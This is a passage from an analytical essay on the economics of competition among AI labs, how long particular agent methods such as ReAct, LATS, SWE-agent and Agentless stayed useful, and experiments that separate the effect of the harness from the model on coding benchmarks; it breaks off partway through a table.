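Their explanation starts with two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms that compete fiercely earn little, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to innovate when competition is fierce, because catching up would earn it only the thin profits of level firms. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that firms innovate to earn temporary monopoly profits.

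Competition also changes how often the firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so they stay level for a long time and the escape-competition effect has more weight. The Schumpeterian effect outweighs it when competition is fierce, because one firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up.

Where an industry falls on the curve depends on how easily the follower can copy the leader. Suppose a leader's profit is half of the industry's sales. By the paper's formulas, if the follower can't copy for free, more competition reduces innovation over the whole range. At a copying rate of 0.3 in the model's units, the inverted U appears. At 0.5, more competition increases innovation over the whole range, because copying keeps the firms level and competition leads level firms to innovate more.

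The leading AI labs overtake one another every few weeks, so in Aghion and colleagues' theory, competition should push them to innovate. It may do less to push labs that are far behind. The theory's curve relating competition to innovation can't show how many labs would be best, because Aghion and colleagues measured profit margins, not the number of firms, and their model always has two firms in each industry.

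### The prospect of being replaced

A lab also has to consider how long its next advance will stay ahead. In the growth model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, an innovation earns profits until a better one destroys them, a process Schumpeter had called creative destruction. If a method earns a steady profit each year and rivals replace it at rate λ, its value is one year's profit divided by (r + λ), where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, a method that rivals never replace is worth 20 years of profit, while one that lasts a year on average is worth slightly less than one year's profit. Firms that expect fast progress later therefore have less reason to invest now.

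Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this process among language models using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one setting. The typical frontier model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and had about 4% of it left after a year. Four fifths of the lost share went to rivals' newer models, and most of the rest went to newer models from the same maker.

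The decline had a half-life of nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play. There was no decline in translation. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it has a large effect on the overall result. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a large company with a negotiated contract, which may keep the same model for longer.

A falling share reduces a model's revenue less when the market is growing fast. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the typical model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. The prospect of replacement may therefore discourage AI labs less than the 12-week figure suggests.

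Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from innovation than a competitive firm does, because profits from the new product partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. This argument applies little to AI labs. Most of the market share a lab loses goes to rivals, so it can't protect its old revenue by holding back a better model.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a finished model from the capability its developer carries into the next one. The carried-over capability loses value at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so it halves in roughly 12 to 17 months. It presumably includes the developer's methods as well as its data and know-how, so methods probably outlive the models built with them. But the rate applies to all of these combined, so it doesn't show how long any single method lasts.

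The firms in Loury's model invest too much, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI developers invest too little. Loury left out benefits that customers receive without paying. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the revenue a new model takes from rivals is only three quarters as large as those benefits. Their calculation takes the developers' strategies as given, so it doesn't show how developers would respond to more rivals.

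### When ideas get harder to find

Models of a single race leave out what happens in the next one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity in this field had fallen by 6.8% a year.

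"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by around 10% a year on average across a large sample of firms. It also fell across the whole American economy, which suggests that new fields have not made up for exhausted ones. Since the 1930s, research effort there has risen 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

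If agent methods follow the same pattern, extra labs speed up the field only temporarily. Suppose that each improvement makes the next one 10% harder to find, and that eight labs that never duplicate each other's work need three months for the first. After 22 improvements, which take them about 18 years, the next one takes two years, as long as a single lab would have needed for the first. Research effort would have to keep growing to maintain the original pace.

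AI research effort is growing very quickly for now. OpenAI's computing capacity has increased roughly fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Growth that fast could offset a much steeper fall in research productivity than Bloom and colleagues found, so rapid improvement in agents is not evidence that good ideas remain easy to find. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity in computer chips may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, as researchers used up the easier ideas sooner. If AI research effort grew more slowly, new agent methods would probably replace old ones more slowly too.

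### Races between AI labs

Several economists have recently adapted race models to AI companies, usually to study safety. In Gan's model, labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake.

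| Number of labs | Computing power each puts into research | Length of the race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum allowed) | 14.6 months |

In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race because each lab works harder. Each lab brings its own computing power, and none benefits from another's discoveries. Gan chose the 50% figure for three labs in advance and set the strength of the contest to match, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast. The main version of the model also keeps total risk fixed at a given level of research. If each new lab adds its own risk instead, the labs may do less research as their number grows.

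In a further result, labs publish every finding immediately, and the race lasts 69 months, nearly four times as long as with three secretive labs. Nobody can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed, and each lab takes account of the whole risk that its research creates. This result depends heavily on the threat of catastrophe and on leaving income from customers out of the labs' goals. Gan also notes that real labs publish late and incompletely. Still, the result suggests that sharing ideas can remove a reason to look for them, even while it saves labs from repeating each other's work.

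*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. In the model, total speed rises because the firms move resources from safety to speed. The exponent a describes how much research a lab gets from a given amount of computing power, not how it divides resources between safety and speed. An industry that splits into more firms can therefore take resources from other work and speed up, even if its research becomes less efficient.

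Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay releasing an AI system so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. Firms are more likely to race to release too early when their technologies are similar.

### Which assumptions fit, and how to find out

AI labs share many of their ideas, willingly or not. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks and is copied so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. In the simplest economic model of a race, the losers' work is worth nothing once somebody wins. When the losers can copy the winner, they start the next race from almost the same point, so the field gains more from each discovery but the discoverer gains less. Still, the rewards in a fast-growing market seem large enough, so far, to keep the leading labs investing.

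Computing power is scarce enough that how labs divide a fixed supply matters, at least over a year or two and for methods that need large training runs. Over longer periods, competition may attract the money to build more, in which case a new lab adds to the supply as well as drawing on it.

The assumption of independent work fits worst. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several other labs built their own within months. When eight labs work on the same idea, it is more likely that one of them gets it right soon, but they are still exploring only one idea. A large lab can also pursue several approaches at once. Sah and Stiglitz even argue, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, that the amount of research need not depend on the number of firms. In the formula for the race, n should therefore count independent approaches, which may be more or fewer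 than the number of labs.

To measure a, a lab could randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how many useful methods they found. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes randomised trials to answer a closely related question, how far researchers can replace computing power. The trials would have to cover harness work and training separately, and include some very large budgets to show whether a rises above 1.

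Measuring duplication would take records from several labs showing, for each successful method, who was working on it before the first announcement, how far they had got and what they had abandoned. Release dates aren't enough, because a lab that released second may have finished quickly only after learning that the method worked.

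## How long particular agent methods lasted

Outsiders do not have the labs' records, but they can use public information to estimate how long individual agent methods last. Seven methods are well known enough to trace, from the ReAct loop of 2022 to agents trained directly for research or computer use. Stronger models made three of them largely unnecessary within about a year of their appearance, but the oldest is still in everyday use.

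### Four overlapping stages

In their 2026 survey, Guo and colleagues divide the history of agents into four stages, according to what engineers spent their effort on.

In the first stage, researchers worked on the prompt. A few solved examples, or an instruction to reason step by step, could bring out abilities the model already had. But rewording the prompt could not give the model facts it lacked or keep it up to date as a situation changed.

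In the second stage, engineers worked on context, building systems that fetched documents, stored memories and described tools to the model. Guo and colleagues write the context as C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where each c is a component, such as an instruction or a tool's output, and A is the function that combines them. Engineers then improve the agent by improving A rather than the wording of one instruction. These systems prepared the model well for each step but had no built-in way to detect that the agent had gone off course.

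In the third stage, developers added control through the harness, using tests, saved checkpoints and error recovery. In the fourth, they train planning, tool use and recovery into the model itself. Some also revise the model and the harness together as the agent gains experience.

Guo and colleagues stress that all four stages coexist today, and the stages can't be used to date methods because one method can fit more than one stage. The survey lists ReAct with the prompting methods of the first stage, but it describes the third stage as a loop in which the model acts, observes the result and decides what to do next, which is also how ReAct works.

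### A loop from 2022

Shunyu Yao developed ReAct with colleagues at Princeton University and Google during a Google internship. At the time, some methods had models reason in writing without looking anything up, and others had them act without writing down their reasons. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. It enlarges the set of actions an agent can take, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything that can be expressed in language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world but stays in the context, where later steps can build on it.

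PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, learned from a few handwritten examples to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. When answering a question, for example, it could search Wikipedia for an article, look up a phrase in that article, or give its answer.

ReAct's first results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without any lookup. On checking factual claims, it scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning alone. Its gains were larger on interactive tasks, where it was given only one or two examples and compared with agents trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 tasks. It beat them by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

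*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, success in ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on mixing thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If that is right, ReAct's early scores are weak evidence that written thoughts help. The scores are still compatible with the loop being useful, because an agent that gets no observations can't find out whether a drawer is empty.

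The ReAct loop is still in use. METR lists ReAct, Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses it chooses from when it measures time horizons. The team that maintains the SWE-bench coding benchmark compares language models by running them all in what it calls "just a simple ReAct agent loop". ReAct's handwritten examples matter much less now, because reasoning models write out their thoughts without being shown how. People who mention ReAct today often mean little more than a loop of acting and observing.

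### Self-prompting and search

Two well-known attempts to improve on the plain loop followed in 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, an independent game developer, released the first, AutoGPT, in March. The user gave it a broad goal at the start. GPT-4 then repeatedly set its own subtasks, chose a command and criticised its plan, and the program fed each result into the next prompt.

AutoGPT became famous as a program people could try. It had no controlled experiment, so there is no first score to compare with later ones. Its central idea, having the agent work out the steps itself, is now ordinary. Coding agents normally do this from a one-line request, and a good model needs no special prompt to do it. Models got better at planning gradually, so any date for AutoGPT's replacement would be arbitrary. The project continues, and Guo and colleagues list it among open-source platforms for building custom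 agents.

The second attempt tackled a different weakness. A plain loop follows one path, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, let the agent explore many paths. Their method, LATS, came from the University of Illinois and the small Lapis Labs. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had proved successful in the board game Go, and works like this:

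1. The program starts at the beginning of the task and picks the most promising branch of what the agent has tried so far.
2. The model proposes several next actions, usually five, and the program tries each one.
3. The model scores each new branch. Actions that the model proposes repeatedly get a higher score.
4. The program follows the best branch to its end and updates the scores of every step along the way.
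5. If the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and this note goes into later prompts.

The program picks the branch s with the highest value of V(s) + w√(ln N(p) / N(s)). V(s) is the branch's score, N(s) is how often the program has visited it, N(p) is how often it has visited the step before, and w sets the weight on exploring. Rarely visited branches get a bonus, which keeps the search from settling too early on one idea.

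LATS, a tree search method, solved a record 92.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using GPT-4. GPT-4 alone solved 80.1%. But Reflexion, a simpler method in which the model writes a self-criticism and then retries, had already reached 91.0%, so LATS solved only about three more problems than Reflexion.

On the weaker GPT-3.5, LATS scored 83.8% and Reflexion 68.1%. Tree search removed about half of Reflexion's errors on the weaker model but only a fifth on the stronger one. This is an early sign that better models would need tree search less, although the difference on the stronger model was three problems, too few to be sure. HumanEval can no longer be used to test this because, according to Guo and colleagues, frontier models have nearly exhausted it.

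LATS also had practical limits. On HotpotQA it got 63% of 100 questions right, compared with 32% for ReAct, but the test environment told the agent whether each answer was correct and allowed it 50 attempts, which few users can do. Each success took about 173,000 tokens on average, and Zhou and colleagues list the amount of computation as one of two main limitations. The other is that the agent must be able to return to an earlier state, which is easy with text but impossible once an agent has sent an email.

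The best candidate for a successor to LATS is the reasoning model, which arrived 11 months later. It can try an idea, abandon it and try another within a single answer, without an outside program to manage the search. The match is loose, because a reasoning model explores ideas in text while LATS tries out actions in an environment. A simpler form of search is also still in use. The SWE-bench team says some of the best systems on its general leaderboard make several attempts and review them.

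### Tools that models outgrew

In 2024 researchers turned to the tools inside the loop. A team at Princeton found that GPT-4 Turbo could not work reliably in a Linux shell, the text window where human programmers comfortably type commands to a computer. The shell had no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gave no warning when a change was invalid.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the model an interface designed for it. Searches returned up to 50 results, or a message to narrow the query if there were more. A file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time. The editing command checked the new code for errors and discarded invalid changes. To save space, the harness shortened all but the five most recent observations to one line each. SWE-agent was still a ReAct loop, with one thought and one command at each step.

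SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench. The previous best, a system that retrieved relevant files and wrote a fix in one go, had solved 3.8%. On SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, the new interface solved 18%, and the same model with a plain shell solved 11%. Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Lite |
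|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| Without the search commands | 15.7% |
| With the full history kept | 15.0% |
| With whole files displayed | 12.7% |
| Without the editing command | 10.3% |

In July 2025, members of the same team, now at Princeton and Stanford, released mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines long, and its only tool is the shell. It omits the search commands, the editing command and the history shortening that had helped GPT-4 Turbo, and keeps the full history instead. It still solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified at its release, and later over 74% with Gemini 3 Pro.

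SWE-agent's developers write in the *mini-swe-agent* documentation that they put a lot of emphasis on special tools in 2024, but that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all". They now recommend mini-swe-agent as the default and SWE-agent for people who want to experiment with tools. This is more credible than developers' usual praise for their newest product, because they were also calling most of their own earlier invention unnecessary, 14 months after publishing it. However, they say only that mini-swe-agent works "nearly as well", so better tools may still help somewhat.

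The jump from 12.47% to 65% does not measure the effect of changing the harness, because the two agents also ran on different models and different sets of tasks. Reviewers had screened one of the task sets, SWE-bench Verified, for faults.

Some of the screened tasks were still flawed. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, just after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), which it called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Yet Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that April, scored 93.9%. That left only about 30 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82.

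The model may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or it may have remembered the original fixes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be trusted unless its makers publish the results of such audits and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

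These faults also weaken the case that special tools are obsolete. A model that has memorized where a bug was doesn't need a good search command to find it. The tools that mini-SWE-agent left out might still be useful on a company's private code, which wasn't in the model's training data.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes interfaces like SWE-agent's as "transitional mechanisms" that will matter less once developers design software for agents to operate directly. SWE-agent's interface did prove temporary, but because models learned to use the unchanged shell.

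### A pipeline that took decisions away from the model

Two months after SWE-agent, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois asked in *Agentless* whether coding needed agents at all. They saw three weaknesses in the agents of the time. The agents used complicated tools incorrectly and chose badly among many possible actions, over as many as 30 or 40 turns. They also could not recognise misleading information, so one wrong step could affect everything after it.

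Agentless takes every task through the same three phases, so the model never decides what to do next. The first phase locates the fault. The model first sees only the names of the project's files and folders and ranks the most suspicious files, while a separate search adds files whose text resembles the problem description. The model then narrows the choice to particular functions, and finally to the lines that need to change. In the second phase, it writes several candidate fixes. In the third, it writes tests that reproduce the fault, and Agentless runs these along with the project's existing tests to choose among the fixes.

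Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at a cost of $0.70, according to the current version of the paper, which Xia and colleagues revised after OpenAI announced o1. That was the best result of any open-source system at the time and well above SWE-agent's original 18%, though newer models probably account for part of the difference. By this measure, a rival had beaten SWE-agent within months, long before stronger models made SWE-agent's tools unnecessary.

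OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. Xia and colleagues also read through the benchmark and found that 4.3% of the task descriptions contained the exact solution and 10% left out information needed to solve the task. They report that OpenAI acknowledged this work when it released SWE-bench Verified.

All three were weaknesses of 2024 models, and as models overcame them, there was less reason to use a fixed pipeline. OpenAI's own Codex now lets the model choose each step. The release of mini-SWE-agent in July 2025 is a reasonable date for the change, though no single event marks it. From then on, a bare loop was good enough for the makers of SWE-bench to use as their standard way of comparing models. By that measure, Agentless lasted about 12 months. Coding agents still often use one of its steps, writing a test that reproduces a bug before they try to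 fix it.

### Training the agent itself

Training agents directly predates ReAct. The systems that ReAct beat in ALFWorld and WebShop had learned from human examples or by trial and error, but each was trained for a single environment. Large language models brought broad knowledge to the same tasks, and for a while prompting them well worked better than training a narrower system over thousands of practice runs.

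Yao and colleagues could already see that this might not last. They collected 3,000 successful ReAct runs and trained smaller versions of PaLM to imitate them. On HotpotQA, a trained model with 8 billion parameters did better than a 62-billion-parameter model with any prompt they tried. In the LATS paper's comparison on WebShop, a fine-tuned model fully met the customer's request 45% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5 with tree search. Tree search did better on a score that gave credit for partial matches.

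In early 2025, training became the basis of major products. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, in February. The company trained both with reinforcement learning. Other groups published trained agents the same year. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that combines programming with computer use, describes UI-TARS, which learned to operate a computer from screenshots, and OpenCUA, which came with the human demonstrations and data-processing tools needed to train other agents. Guo and colleagues add WebRL and ComputerRL, which learned in settings close to those where they would work.

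Hand-built designs persisted in computer use. Agent S2, also from 2025, pairs a general planner with specialist components for operating the screen. Trained agents also still need a harness. Guo and colleagues write that training "shifts the division of labor rather than removing the harness". Training replaces much of the prompting and hand-written planning that earlier harnesses contained.

### Seven lifetimes

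The table measures each method from its first publication or release. For those still in use, it counts the months up to December 2026.

| Method and start | Originator | First result | What took over | Time | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop, October 2022 | Princeton and Google | 34 points above trained agents in ALFWorld | Nothing yet | 50 months so far | Kept |
| AutoGPT, March 2023 | Independent developer | No controlled test | Models that plan unprompted | No clear date | Absorbed |
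| LATS, October 2023 | University of Illinois and Lapis Labs | 92.7% on HumanEval | Reasoning models, September 2024 | 11 months | Mostly absorbed |
| SWE-agent's interface, May 2024 | Princeton | 12.47% on SWE-bench | Stronger models with a plain shell, July 2025 | 14 months | Beaten by Agentless, then absorbed |
| Agentless, July 2024 | University of Illinois | 32% on SWE-bench Lite | Stronger models in a plain loop, July 2025 | 12 months | Absorbed |
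| Agents trained end to end, January 2025 | OpenAI, ByteDance and others | In a 2022 forerunner, a trained 8B model beat a prompted 62B one | Nothing yet | 23 months so far | Kept |
| mini-SWE-agent, July 2025 | Princeton and Stanford | 65% on SWE-bench Verified | Nothing yet | 17 months so far | Kept |

The three methods with an end date lasted about a year each, but that can't be taken as the average for agent methods because it leaves out every method still in use. Excluding AutoGPT, the other six methods were in use for a total of 127 months, and three were replaced in that time, or one for every 42 months of use. If the risk of replacement were constant, three replacements would be compatible with an average life of anywhere from 14 months to 17 years.

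The risk clearly differs between methods. LATS, the SWE-agent interface and Agentless each made up for something that models did badly, such as recovering from a mistake or editing a file, and better models made that help unnecessary. The ReAct loop gives the model information about the outside world that even a more capable model could not have in advance. On this reasoning, a method that corrects a model's weakness should last about as long as the weakness does, while one that supplies information or access should last much longer. mini-SWE-agent is of the second kind, since it does little more than give the model a shell. But it is still new, and the pattern comes from the same few cases it is meant to explain.

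The end dates also involve judgement. Those for SWE-agent and Agentless both rest on the release of mini-SWE-agent, so they are not independent evidence. SWE-agent lasted 14 months by this measure, but only a few months if it is counted as replaced once Agentless outscored it. If it is counted as replaced only when nobody uses its tools any more, it has no end date yet, because people still use them.

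Finally, the table covers only famous methods, which are a minority. Researchers publish many prompts, memory systems and multi-agent designs that few people ever adopt, and including them would shorten the typical lifespan. But the table also omits simple, unnamed techniques, such as running the tests after each change, and some of those may last as long as the loop.

### Who invented them and who made them common

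Universities helped originate five of the seven methods, four of them without a large lab. Of the six methods that work through the harness, only ReAct involved a large lab, through Google's researchers. This suggests that large labs mainly absorb ideas from elsewhere, and the later history of some of the methods supports that. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate its models, and mini-SWE-agent's makers say that Meta and Nvidia use it. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first showing experimentally that interface design matters. The term "harness engineering" came later, from the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and from OpenAI.

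Start-ups influenced the universities in turn. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) traces the wave of coding agents to the start-up Cognition's announcement of Devin in early 2024, and describes SWE-agent and Agentless as parallel efforts by research groups. Xia and colleagues go further and credit Devin with inspiring much of the work in both universities and industry. Cognition had given its agent a planner, a file editor, a terminal and a web search tool. The academic papers added open code and measurements of which parts of an agent helped.

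The count of originators is biased toward universities, because their researchers build careers on publishing, while companies often keep their methods to themselves. A lab could have used a better file viewer than SWE-agent's in 2023 without anyone outside knowing. Harness methods also suit university budgets. Yang and colleagues capped their spending at $4 per task. Reinforcement learning for a frontier agent costs far more. Large companies were among the first to turn it into widely used products, although universities contributed to OpenCUA and several similar projects.

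Large labs also invented some of the techniques these methods depend on. Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning, and ReAct combined that reasoning with actions. A university group can publish an excellent harness, but how long it remains useful depends heavily on the next few models, most of which large labs build.

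## Experiments that separate the harness from the model

Controlled comparisons separate the effect of the harness from that of the model by changing one part at a time. The scores of SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent did not allow this separation.

### What each design can show

An experimenter can measure how much different harnesses help a model by running that model in each of them, but the results don't show whether the next model will need the same help. Running several models in the same harness shows how much models have improved, but not whether one harness is still better than another.

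Finding out how long a harness improvement lasts takes both kinds of change. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the gain from replacing an old harness with a new one is

g(M) = B(M, H_new) − B(M, H_old).

Researchers then have to measure this gain on successive generations of models. If it holds steady, the improvement lasts, but if it shrinks towards zero, newer models perform about as well without the improvement.

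In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses. Their minimal harness never shortened the context, retried a failed step or checked the work. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Each model tried the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each harness.

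| Tasks solved | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Differences between the harnesses' averages account for nearly 90% of the variance among the nine scores, and differences between the models' averages account for about 3%. The rest comes from particular pairings of model and harness, such as GLM-5.1's unusually large benefit from the full harness.

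The choice of models and harnesses made a result like this likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models close together on a leaderboard, and their minimal harness lacks features that ordinary coding agents have. They count six cases in which two models swap places when the harness changes, but three of those depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. Because the three models date from the same period, the grid can't show whether the full harness would help their successors.

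### Large differences between harnesses

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), used a much larger set of results from the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and records cost as well as accuracy. On each benchmark, it usually runs a model in both its general-purpose harness and one designed for that benchmark.

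In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialist harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year as models improve, so such a switch cuts costs by as much as roughly two years of model progress.

They also asked whether harnesses or models explain more of the variation in accuracy at a given cost. A regression on cost and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the harness's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's identity.

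Both results depend on the baseline. HAL's general harness makes the model take every action by writing Python code, which works badly for some models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote HAL scores on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 solved 46% of tasks in SWE-agent and 12% in HAL's harness. That makes HAL's harness an easy baseline to beat. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialist harnesses may also be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they would do worse on other work.

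In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The harnesses were a plain ReAct loop, one that writes a plan and then carries it out, and one with separate planning, acting and rating roles. Starace published predictions before running the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% in the three-role harness.

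That 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses shared the same tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus almost equally. Much of the gap may therefore come from the tools rather than the division into roles. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a model that cannot reason at length probably gains more from a separate planning step.

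*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) estimated the effects of harnesses and models separately on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Picking the best harness seemed to improve results about as much as picking the best model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from another coding benchmark, where the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

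Guo and colleagues found 20 models on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard with results in at least three harnesses. The median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. However, teams can tune a harness before they submit it, and this difference tends to grow with the number of entries. Two harnesses picked at random would usually differ by less.

### Small differences between harnesses

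Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding harness, has had about ten releases a week, while VS Code, Microsoft's popular code editor, has had fewer than one. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen Code's frequent releases made it better. They ran 35 successive releases with the same Qwen model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task, for a total of 3,500 runs.

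The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with scores ranging from 23% to 39%. There was no statistically significant upward trend, and one of the earliest versions had the highest score. The average number of tokens per task rose more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than the version published a day earlier and solved exactly as many tasks. That release had passed all the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

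Much of the variation in scores between releases is due to chance. The two runs of a task gave different results about 12% of the time. At that rate, the scores of 35 equally good releases would spread over about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed. This noise could have hidden an improvement of a few points over the whole series.

The test was also biased towards finding no progress. The model was fairly weak, each task had a ten-minute limit, and some of the developers' work went into features that the benchmark does not measure, such as support for more human languages. A stronger model might have made better use of the later versions. Still, the number of releases is a poor measure of progress in harnesses.

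Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. They ran two models in each harness on 50 tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark. With the same model, the harnesses' success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. One task is worth two points, so most of those differences could be due to chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

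The 40-fold figure is uncertain because the harnesses count tokens differently. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn. That is very low for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history every turn, so its count may leave out some of this repeated text. This could also explain why OpenHands appears to use 23 to 30 times as many tokens as Goose. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable because both counts include repeated text. OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands for the same success rate.

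*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports one model's scores in eight set-ups, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and three modes of DeepSeek's own harness. The scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The simplest harnesses scored highest on both benchmarks.

These results differ from the larger ones mostly because of the choice of harnesses. Gaps of 20 points or more tend to involve a harness that lacks basic features or suits the model badly. Gaps stayed below 10 points in the tests by Vats and Golev and by DeepSeek, which ran one model in several established, general-purpose harnesses. Leaderboard gaps often fall in between, perhaps because some entrants have tuned their harnesses to the benchmark. A developer who already uses a good harness can therefore expect a much smaller gain in tasks solved from switching than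 the largest figures suggest, though the possible cost savings are greater.

### Does the gap close as models improve?

In a survey, Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores that seem to show harnesses becoming less important. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 20 points depending on the harness, from 33.6% to 53.6%, while scores in the survey's combined entry for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by only 4.4 points, from 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread may have shrunk because newer models do for themselves what the better harnesses did, because too few unsolved tasks remain for a harness to make much difference, or because the figures mix different models.

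Mixing models explains most of the difference. The 33.6% score dates from June 2024, before Anthropic released an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. Without that score, the spread on Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 20 points to 4.6, almost the same as the 4.4 on the later models. The 4.4-point spread also mixes models, since the 73.2% score is from Opus 4 and the two higher scores are from Opus 4.5.

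A fairer test compares the same two harnesses across models. The survey has the data for this on mini-SWE-agent and a version of SWE-agent with editing tools. The last two columns correct for the ceiling in different ways.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gap | Ratio of odds | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 1.54 | 22% |
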